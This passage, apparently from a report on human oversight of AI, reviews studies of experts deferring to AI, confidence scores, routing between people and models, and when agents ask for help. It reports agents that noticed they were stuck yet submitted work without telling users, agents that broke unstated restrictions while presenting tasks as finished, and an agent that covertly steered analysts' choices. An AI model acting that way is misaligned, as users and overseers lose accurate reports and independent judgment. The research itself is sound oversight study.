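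### Doubting oneself before the AI

In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, participants who had classified a recording unaided often abandoned a right answer when the system contradicted it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants began to doubt themselves before doubting the system.

Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the system did. Their confidence was significantly lower by the third block, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Their trust was not significantly lower until the fourth. Participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, so a doctor who kept disagreeing with it might well have concluded that the problem was their own hearing. Even in the last block, where the system was wrong every time, the average response to the statement "I trust the system" was neutral, at 3.03 out of 5.

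At the start, a doctor would have been right to think this way. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of recordings correctly and believes that the system judges 96% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the system is right six times out of seven when they disagree, so a doctor who judges each disagreement separately should defer to the system.

But the same doctor should expect to disagree with the system on only about two recordings in ten. This rises to about five in ten once the system's accuracy has dropped to 50%, and to about eight in ten when it reaches 0%. The sign of failure is the rise in disagreements, so the doctor has to keep a rough count of them while concentrating on each new recording. Participants were not told which answers had been right, so the count was one of the few clues they had.

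A computer can easily keep that count. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can track changes across many patients. A hospital could, for example, investigate any week in which doctors overruled a system twice as often as usual. But if the doctors gave way each time they disagreed, the hospital's records would show only agreement, unless the software had stored each doctor's first answer.

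Schlicker and colleagues call the self-doubt explanation tentative, and they hadn't planned to test it. Listening to 40 recordings in a fixed order could make anyone less confident by the end. Over the experiment, confidence after seeing the recommendation fell by almost exactly as much as trust did, about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Researchers could test the explanation properly by telling one group that the system was 96% accurate and another that it was 70% accurate, and comparing how many right answers each group gave up.

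### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. People who see the answer first may never look for an alternative, whereas those who have already examined the evidence should be able to use it as a prompt to think again. To test this, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and 24 to see the recommendation first. They expected the first group to catch more errors.

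Overall, committing first made no difference to accuracy. In the last block, participants who had committed first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% in the other group. They were also no better at noticing the system's decline. Three people in each group mentioned it unprompted. When asked, 33% of those who had committed first said they had noticed it, compared with 42% of the others.

This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, because scores varied widely within each group of 24 and the gap in the last block is less than two standard errors. But the result counts against the assumption that people overlook an AI's errors mainly because they haven't thought about the case themselves. These participants had listened to the recording and written down an answer, which was often right, but forcing didn't help them decide whether to believe their own answer or the system's.

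Dong and colleagues' raters also gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, and they mostly kept them. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. The raters had read a warning that the AI could be wrong, while the doctors had read that it was 96% accurate. Scoring pacing is also partly a matter of taste, so a rater may feel entitled to disagree with the AI, while the presence of a heart murmur is a matter of fact. It seems plausible that what people believe about a system matters more than whether they answer before seeing its answer, but neither experiment tested that. Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so their study can't show the effect of committing first.

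Cognitive forcing might be worth using for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues point out that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control out of much the same concern. Forcing takes longer, however, and the benefit would have to be weighed against that extra time. It might also work better for people who are trained as overseers or have more information about the patient.

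### Following an agent when neither option is wrong

Much expert work consists of choices with no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand their work to an agent still make these choices themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin on which that article is based, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialised in causal inference, the methods for estimating what effect something has had.

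The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had offered its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Before the analysts could estimate the gain, they had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options.

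| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Look at changes over time in farms that enrolled and farms that didn't | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Only those enrolled | The full membership |
| How much each farm counts | All count equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

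Each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its option honestly, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly favoured the other one. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

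The analysts often hadn't formed a view before they heard the agent's. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, according to KIberblick's German report on the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

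These results show that analysts deferred to the agent, but they can't be used to calculate how often analysts catch errors, because neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong preference could reasonably take the agent's advice. The analysts might have objected far more often if the agent had recommended an indefensible method, but the experiment didn't test that.

For the same reason, as KIberblick points out, a reviewer who checked the finished analysis for mistakes would not find the agent's influence. The analysts' own accounts wouldn't reveal it either. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Most accurately recalled which options they had chosen, so simple forgetfulness doesn't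 explain their answers. The data scientist Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence.

The coin flips probably affected the advice the board would have received. A fifth flip set whether the agent favoured extending or closing the service, and this moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. The result fits the way the task worked, because the earlier choices had already produced an estimate above or below the threshold by the time an analyst made the recommendation.

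A single analyst who follows the agent's arbitrary choice between two reasonable options may do no harm, but the danger grows when many analysts use the same agent. With no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten analysts working separately could therefore arrive at the same recommendation and appear to confirm one another, although their judgments may not be independent.

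### The analysts who worked without the agent

The same study also suggests that refusing to use the agent is risky. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 50 used the agent and 11 chose to work without it. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), gives the results for both groups. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and in 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

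Those percentages correspond to six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Participants chose whether to use the agent, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who declined it may have been less practised at this sort of analysis or put in less effort. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but only random assignment could show how much of it was due to the agent.

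If much of it was, the agent improved the work that has right answers but also quietly took over choices that have none. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's opinion before giving their own. Asking first is a form of cognitive forcing. It would need testing before anyone relied on it, because analysts who had taken a side often gave it up, and forcing didn't help with the heart sounds. Presenting the best argument for each option might help more, because the agent in this experiment rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

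The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and the experiment used one task with artificial data. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Someone who had worked in farming might have had a firm view on whether yield per hectare or yield relative to costs was the better measure, and stuck to it.

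### Whether more expertise helped

The most direct test of whether expertise helps would compare experts with novices on the same errors, but none of these four experiments was designed to do that. Three did test whether more experienced participants behaved differently, and found little sign that they did.

In the heart-sound experiment, the conclusions stayed the same after adjusting for participants' work experience and self-rated skill. But only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced doctors, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference between them and the others. Few participants worked in cardiology, and the average self-rating for interpreting heart sounds was 3 out of 5. Senior cardiologists might have done much better.

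Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label on harsh marks didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. Still, the comparisons don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers. In the study of analysts, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

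An article in The Transmitter describes an older study with a similar result, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. But six people is a very small group, and if the researchers picked them for their high scores without the software, some decline would be likely by chance alone.

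The same article describes an experiment without AI that did compare experts with novices. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the altered prices influenced them as much as the students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment. The analysts' explanations were similar in that they rarely mentioned the AI.

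These results are consistent with the Claude Code logs, where the gap was mostly between novices and everyone else, because the experiments included few novices. Final-year medical students have learned what a murmur sounds like, and the analysts had to pass a test of causal inference to take part.

Most of the experiments also left out the errors for which domain knowledge matters most. Goulas and colleagues showed the teachers which answers were right, Dong and colleagues discarded errors that required outside knowledge, and the analysts chose between two acceptable options. Only the heart-sound experiment deliberately included errors that took professional training to recognise.

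A direct test would give the same AI outputs to specialists, professionals from other fields and people with no relevant training. Some outputs would contain errors that only someone with subject knowledge could find, and others would contain errors that any careful reader could find. Many would be correct, so that researchers could also measure false alarms. Each participant would also answer some of the questions unaided, so that researchers could distinguish specialists who didn't know the right answer from those who knew it but accepted the AI's wrong one.

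## Tests of whether the system can tell when to call on a person

Specialists don't have time to check everything an AI produces, so it would help if the system could pick out the outputs that most need checking. It could attach a confidence score to each answer so that people or software could send the doubtful ones for review. An agent could also stop partway through a task and ask for help. In tests published in 2026, confidence scores missed many errors that people could have corrected, and agents often carried on without asking for information they needed.

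### Getting a confidence score from a model

The easiest method is to prompt the model to add a confidence figure, such as 80%, to its answer. But whatever made the answer wrong can also make the figure wrong.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score, which researchers call self-consistency. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Researchers can also calculate the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are. If three out of five answers agree, self-consistency is 60% whether or not the other two match each other. The entropy is 0.97 bits if they match and 1.37 bits if they don't, because three different answers suggest more uncertainty than two. Five identical answers have an entropy of zero.

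Repeating the question doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the hospital manager in the earlier example had run the infection analysis five times, every run would probably have taken the diagnosis codes at face value and found the same false rise.

A probe instead uses the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect the activations for many answers that they have already marked right or wrong, then train a small program to predict from those numbers whether a new answer is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the middle of the model's layers at the end of each answer. They used Qwen3.5-9B, which is much smaller than the leading models, because outsiders can't see the activations of most leading models.

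Common ways of training and grading models also encourage overconfidence. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead subtracted three points, guessing would raise the model's average score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

### Calibration and discrimination

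A confidence score can be accurate on average but useless for finding errors. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

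Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

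Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. This table shows three ways it might assign confidence to those answers.

| Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all | 70% for all | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% for all | 85% for all | 0.29 | 1 |
| 80% for five, 60% for two | 80% for one, 60% for two | 0.06 | 0.69 |

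A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check three answers would have to choose them at random. The model in the second row is badly overconfident about its wrong answers, yet a reviewer who checked everything below 90% would find all three errors without checking any correct answers. In the third row, a reviewer who checked the four answers at 60% would find two of the three errors.

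Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. In the second row, software with data on enough earlier answers could learn that 85% from this model means "almost certainly wrong" and change the displayed figure. This kind of correction could not help in the first row, because all ten answers have the same score.

Shi and colleagues measured both properties in two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, close to the third row of the table. Recalibrating the scores reduced the calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 when the researchers pooled questions from different sources, but the error within each source was still between 0.14 and 0.18.

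Pooling results from different kinds of documents can hide calibration errors that cancel out. If a model's stated confidence is always 70%, but it is right 60% of the time on contracts and 80% of the time on invoices, it looks perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two. A lawyer who sees only the contracts gets confidence figures that are ten points too high.

Access to the model's internals helped somewhat. Shi and colleagues also trained an add-on to Qwen3.5-9B that read the question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and estimated whether the answer was right. Its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for self-consistency over five samples, a difference that could be due to chance. But the add-on used about a fifth as much compute, and it did better when the model kept repeating the same mistake. On one set of questions, about whether an agent had behaved suspiciously,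 the model gave five identical answers 62% of the time. The add-on's AUROC on that set was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for self-consistency.

### People and models on the same questions

Shi and colleagues gave people and models the same 3,957 questions to find out whether people could correct the models' errors. The questions were about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, which of two replies a user had preferred, and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers chose questions that a model would often get wrong, so the scores are a poor measure of how accurate these models are in ordinary use.

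The 416 raters came from the online research platform Prolific and were not specialists in the questions' subjects. Three people answered each question unaided, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgments. For each question and condition, the researchers took the most common of the three answers as the human answer.

Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, that score would have been 76.6%.

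People can't capture that gain by overruling Sonnet whenever they disagree with it, because doing so would lower accuracy by 2.8 points. They were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right, a ratio of about 1.5. Under the break-even formula from earlier, they would need a ratio of about 1.9 to improve on Sonnet's 65.3% accuracy.

A person would have been a more useful partner than a second model. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions, and a perfect choice between them would have scored 74.9% on the questions held back for testing. A perfect choice between people and either model would have scored at least 78.1%. People were the least accurate of the three overall, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models'.

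Some of what people contributed was common sense. On one group of household tasks, they correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. They also correctly judged 31 reports about insider trading to be honest that Sonnet had called deceptive. They did much worse on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, which the researchers had written from legislation and medical sources. On the 58 of those questions held back for testing, people scored 38% and Sonnet 85%. Lawyers and doctors might have done far better, but the study didn't include a group of specialists.

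### How AI help changed people's answers

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance, both designed to keep people from simply copying the model.

In the first, Sonnet produced up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument, and the rater picked one. The screen listed the candidates in random order and didn't show which one Sonnet preferred or how confident it was.

In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered each several times, and used the level of agreement among the answers as its confidence. The screen showed the high-confidence answers as suggestions the rater could edit, and left the rest blank for the rater to fill in. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

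| Share of questions that people got right | Unaided | With candidate answers from Sonnet | With smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Unaided people answered about 500 of those correctly, while people who had seen its candidate answers got about 280 right. On questions the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and by 11.5 points with smaller questions. Overall accuracy with smaller questions rose by two points, and a manager who looked only at that figure might not realise that people were catching far fewer of the model's errors.

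Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one on the questions about deception, and 16% on the questions about which reply a user had preferred. In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and mentioned the tip in its report, so the report counted as honest. All three unaided raters judged it correctly, but the three who saw candidate answers all called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

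The second method was supposed to give people the parts that the model was unsure about, but it often left them with nothing to fill in. On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so most raters were reviewing a chain of reasoning that the model had already completed.

These comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the drop. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Each method also used a different model, so the study can't show which method was better. Accuracy on some factual questions fell 26 points among people who saw candidate answers, probably partly because the assisting model had no web search while the version used for comparison did. Still, the overall pattern is much like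 the one in the heart-sound experiment, where people often gave up right answers when the system contradicted them.

If the assistance caused the drop, it also made the human answer less useful as an independent check, because people made more of the same mistakes as the model.

### Choosing between the person and the model automatically

A router is software that decides whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds. The first used whichever answer had the higher confidence score. The second used the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The third used both confidence scores to predict whether the person and the model would each be right.

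They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best router for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person or the model alone. A few pairings did improve accuracy. For example, combining Sonnet with unaided people raised it from 67.0% to 68.0% on the test questions, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

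The weak confidence scores explain much of this. A router has to estimate how likely the person and the model each are to be right, and agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of only 0.64. As a result, some routers hardly used people. One router paired with Gemini always chose the model, so it missed all 418 test questions on which only the people were right. Another chose the model 98% of the time.

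Routers also failed when the model was consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five. The router treated this as maximum confidence and broke ties in the model's favour, which blocked 39 correct human answers.

A router could instead consider the type of question. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini written rules, based on an earlier study, about which questions people tend to answer better, and had it assign each question to a person or to the model. This worked about as well as using the model for every question. The rules were also hard to apply consistently. Under them, questions involving careful step-by-step procedures went to people and those involving formal reasoning went to the model. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, GPT-5.4 mini changed its assignments for 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

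Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may produce better confidence scores. But the more accurate a model is, the better the judgment a router or a human reviewer needs to improve on it. In a narrow field, an organisation could also train a router on its own past cases, where it knows which specialist is good at what. The routers in this study had to handle eight very different sets of questions and had almost no information about the raters.

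### Detecting that an agent is stuck

An agent's record of what it tried gives more evidence of trouble than a single answer does. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) describe AHCE, a system that uses this record to decide when to call an expert. They tested it in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and turn them into tools.

The agent divides each task into steps and has limited time for each. If it runs out of time, the step counts as a failure, and the agent tries to correct itself. After more than three failures in a row, the system contacts a human player. A separate language model then questions the player and turns the answers into a plan the agent can follow.

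The game requires some knowledge that the agent lacked. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, a player needs to know that only a pickaxe can mine stone, so the first pickaxe has to be wooden. It also helps to know that the best way to find stone is to dig down. An agent without that knowledge can wander on the surface until its time runs out.

Ten people who had played Minecraft before acted as the experts.

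| | Medium tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | None |
| Expert reads the agent's log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Language model questions the expert and writes the plan | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Most of the gain on hard tasks came from having an expert at all. Having a model ask the questions added another 14 points and cut the expert's time by about three quarters, presumably because the expert no longer had to read the log to find what had gone wrong.

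The number of failures the system tolerates also matters. On the stone pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply because the agent got into situations it couldn't get out of. On an easier task, making a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five. So the right limit depends on the task's difficulty, which the designer may not know in advance.

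This method works only for failures that stop the agent from making progress. It is easy to check whether a Minecraft agent has the pickaxe, but the agent in the hospital example finished every step on time and would never have triggered a call. A timeout would also have missed the trouble in Nguyen's cosmology project, because the agent kept completing work. Nguyen's rule therefore checks for a lack of improvement instead.

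### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that knows what information it lacks still has to decide whether to interrupt someone. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyse this choice mathematically for agents that share one busy person. Their main example is a manager with several purchasing agents. One agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. It can search the records, ask the manager, or do both at once and withdraw the question if the search succeeds.

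Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let p be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

An agent with no other work to do, whose question is already waiting for the manager, should keep searching while the manager is unavailable as long as

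q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the probability that the manager is available in a period. The average wait for the manager is 1/a periods, so the expression in brackets is what a successful search saves.

Suppose the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The manager is available half the time. The penalty is 1 for each answer from the manager, 1 for each period of delay, and 0.1 for each search. A successful search then avoids a penalty of 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 on average.

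| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds | Expected saving | Worth the cost of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 | Yes |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 | No |

The agent should therefore stop searching after five failures and just wait for the manager. A separate threshold for when to ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager with a notification. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

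It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. An agent that still has to compare suppliers' prices can do that while it waits for an answer, so less of the wait is wasted. In one of Wang, Liu and Wang's examples, one more unit of work changes the agent's best first move from searching to asking, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily worse at its job.

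When several agents are waiting, the best question to answer first depends on all of them. In one example, an agent with an urgent purchase has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and an agent with a less urgent purchase has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer the urgent question first. If there is also a third agent whose answer isn't in the records, the manager should start with the less urgent question. The first agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the manager free to help the third. No method that scores each question separately can get both cases right.

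Wang, Liu and Wang designed a method that accounts for how each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. However, the model assumes that each agent can identify what it is missing and estimate its chance of finding it, and that people always answer correctly.

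### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents often don't notice that information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and introduced 1,131 gaps, three to five per task. Some information was missing, as in a question about "quick" pit stops that didn't define "quick". Some requests were ambiguous, and others were contradictory, such as one that asked about schools in northern California but named schools in the south.

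Agents could ask for help from a person simulated by a language model. The model compared each question with the list of gaps and supplied the missing information if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows how often each agent solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent has to ask | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, agent has to ask |
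|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These drops make the agents look worse at asking good questions than they were, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent that found each gap independently at that rate would find all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time. But no model found more than 37% of the gaps in the programming tasks, where models could often fill a gap with a plausible guess based on common practice.

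An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measured what share of its questions were relevant. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of gaps found, so it is low if either share is low. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% were relevant, would score only 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. On the programming tasks, about a quarter of the model's questions were relevant, and its score was 29.9%.

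When the GPT models failed, they had mostly acted on wrong assumptions without noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that it was stuck and handed in its work anyway, which happened in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems. This suggests that an agent's reasoning sometimes contains warnings that never reach the user. A person who read that reasoning could catch those cases without knowing the subject.

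Asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because many of the gaps became apparent only once work had begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

Newer models have much the same difficulty. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its input. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or unstated. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

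On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model, though mainly because of NullClaw. An organisation might therefore get its agents to ask more questions by changing the software around the model, but it would have to check that the questions were useful.

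The effect of missing information depended on what was missing. Agents completed the task within its restrictions in 76.5% of runs when they had full instructions, and in 12.5% when the instructions didn't state the goal. When the instructions left out the restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks. They broke at least one restriction every time, but a user would have seen a finished task and no sign of a problem.

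The researchers left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated the effect of an answer from the same agent's results with full instructions. By that estimate, answering every question would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The agents mostly failed to ask about rules that they had no reason to suspect existed. Expecting them to ask is a demanding standard, since a new employee might also open a file that nobody had told them to avoid. But the hospital example was similar, because nothing in the records suggested that the codes had changed.

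Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model than the ones in the table, by rewarding questions that targeted a real gap and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than which details database requests tend to omit. The experiment used 30 test tasks in each field, which is too few to say how large the improvement would be elsewhere.

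In these tests, the simulated person always had the right answer. But if an agent asked the hospital manager whether the diagnosis codes had kept the same meaning for ten years, the manager might assume they had and tell the agent to continue. The question would still be useful if it prompted the manager to check with the clinical coder.

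## Experiments on interfaces that show uncertainty

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right, and they tend to guess too high. Researchers have studied several features of an AI's answer that might make people more careful.

| Design | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Hedge in words | The answer begins with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" |
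| Numerical confidence | A percentage or a bar appears beside the answer |
| Highlighting | Colour marks the words or passages that the model was least sure of |
| Warning | The same reminder to check appears with every answer |
| Sources | Links lead to outside pages on the subject |
| Visible contradiction | The explanation contains facts that conflict with the answer |
| Withheld answer | The system gives hints without a conclusion, or waits until the user has tried |

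Any of these might reduce overreliance just by making people distrust everything. Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones is harder. A rough measure of that ability is the catch rate (the share of wrong answers a person rejects) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers they reject). Someone who rejects answers at random scores about zero, whether they reject 20% or 80%. On yes-or-no questions where the AI is right half the time, each two-point gain in this score raises the user's accuracy by one percentage point.

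### What people believe about an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Two models answered questions from a test of school and professional subjects and were right about half the time. A third model answered trivia questions and was right 63% of the time.

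The researchers looked for two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

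The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths and three degrees of confidence, and showed these to 179 of the participants. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The narrower discrimination gap is the more impressive result, because it means people had become better at telling which answers were wrong. The wording gave them information that the usual explanations had left out.

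That information was unusually plentiful because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. Someone whose assistant is confident about nearly everything would see much the same wording each time and learn less from it. The main results also concern people's estimates, so they don't show how often people would have acted on a wrong answer.

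### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested what people do when they see a hedge. They gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

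| What participants saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 21.5 |
| First-person hedges on half | 47.8% | 9.8% | 38.0 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 40.1% | 11.3% | 28.8 |
| No AI | 64.7% | 22.1% | 42.6 |

(For the group without AI, "caught" means that they answered correctly where the AI was wrong, and "rejected" means that they answered incorrectly where it was right.)

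First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The table suggests that they did this by helping people catch errors without making them reject more right answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two wordings. Even with first-person hedges, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

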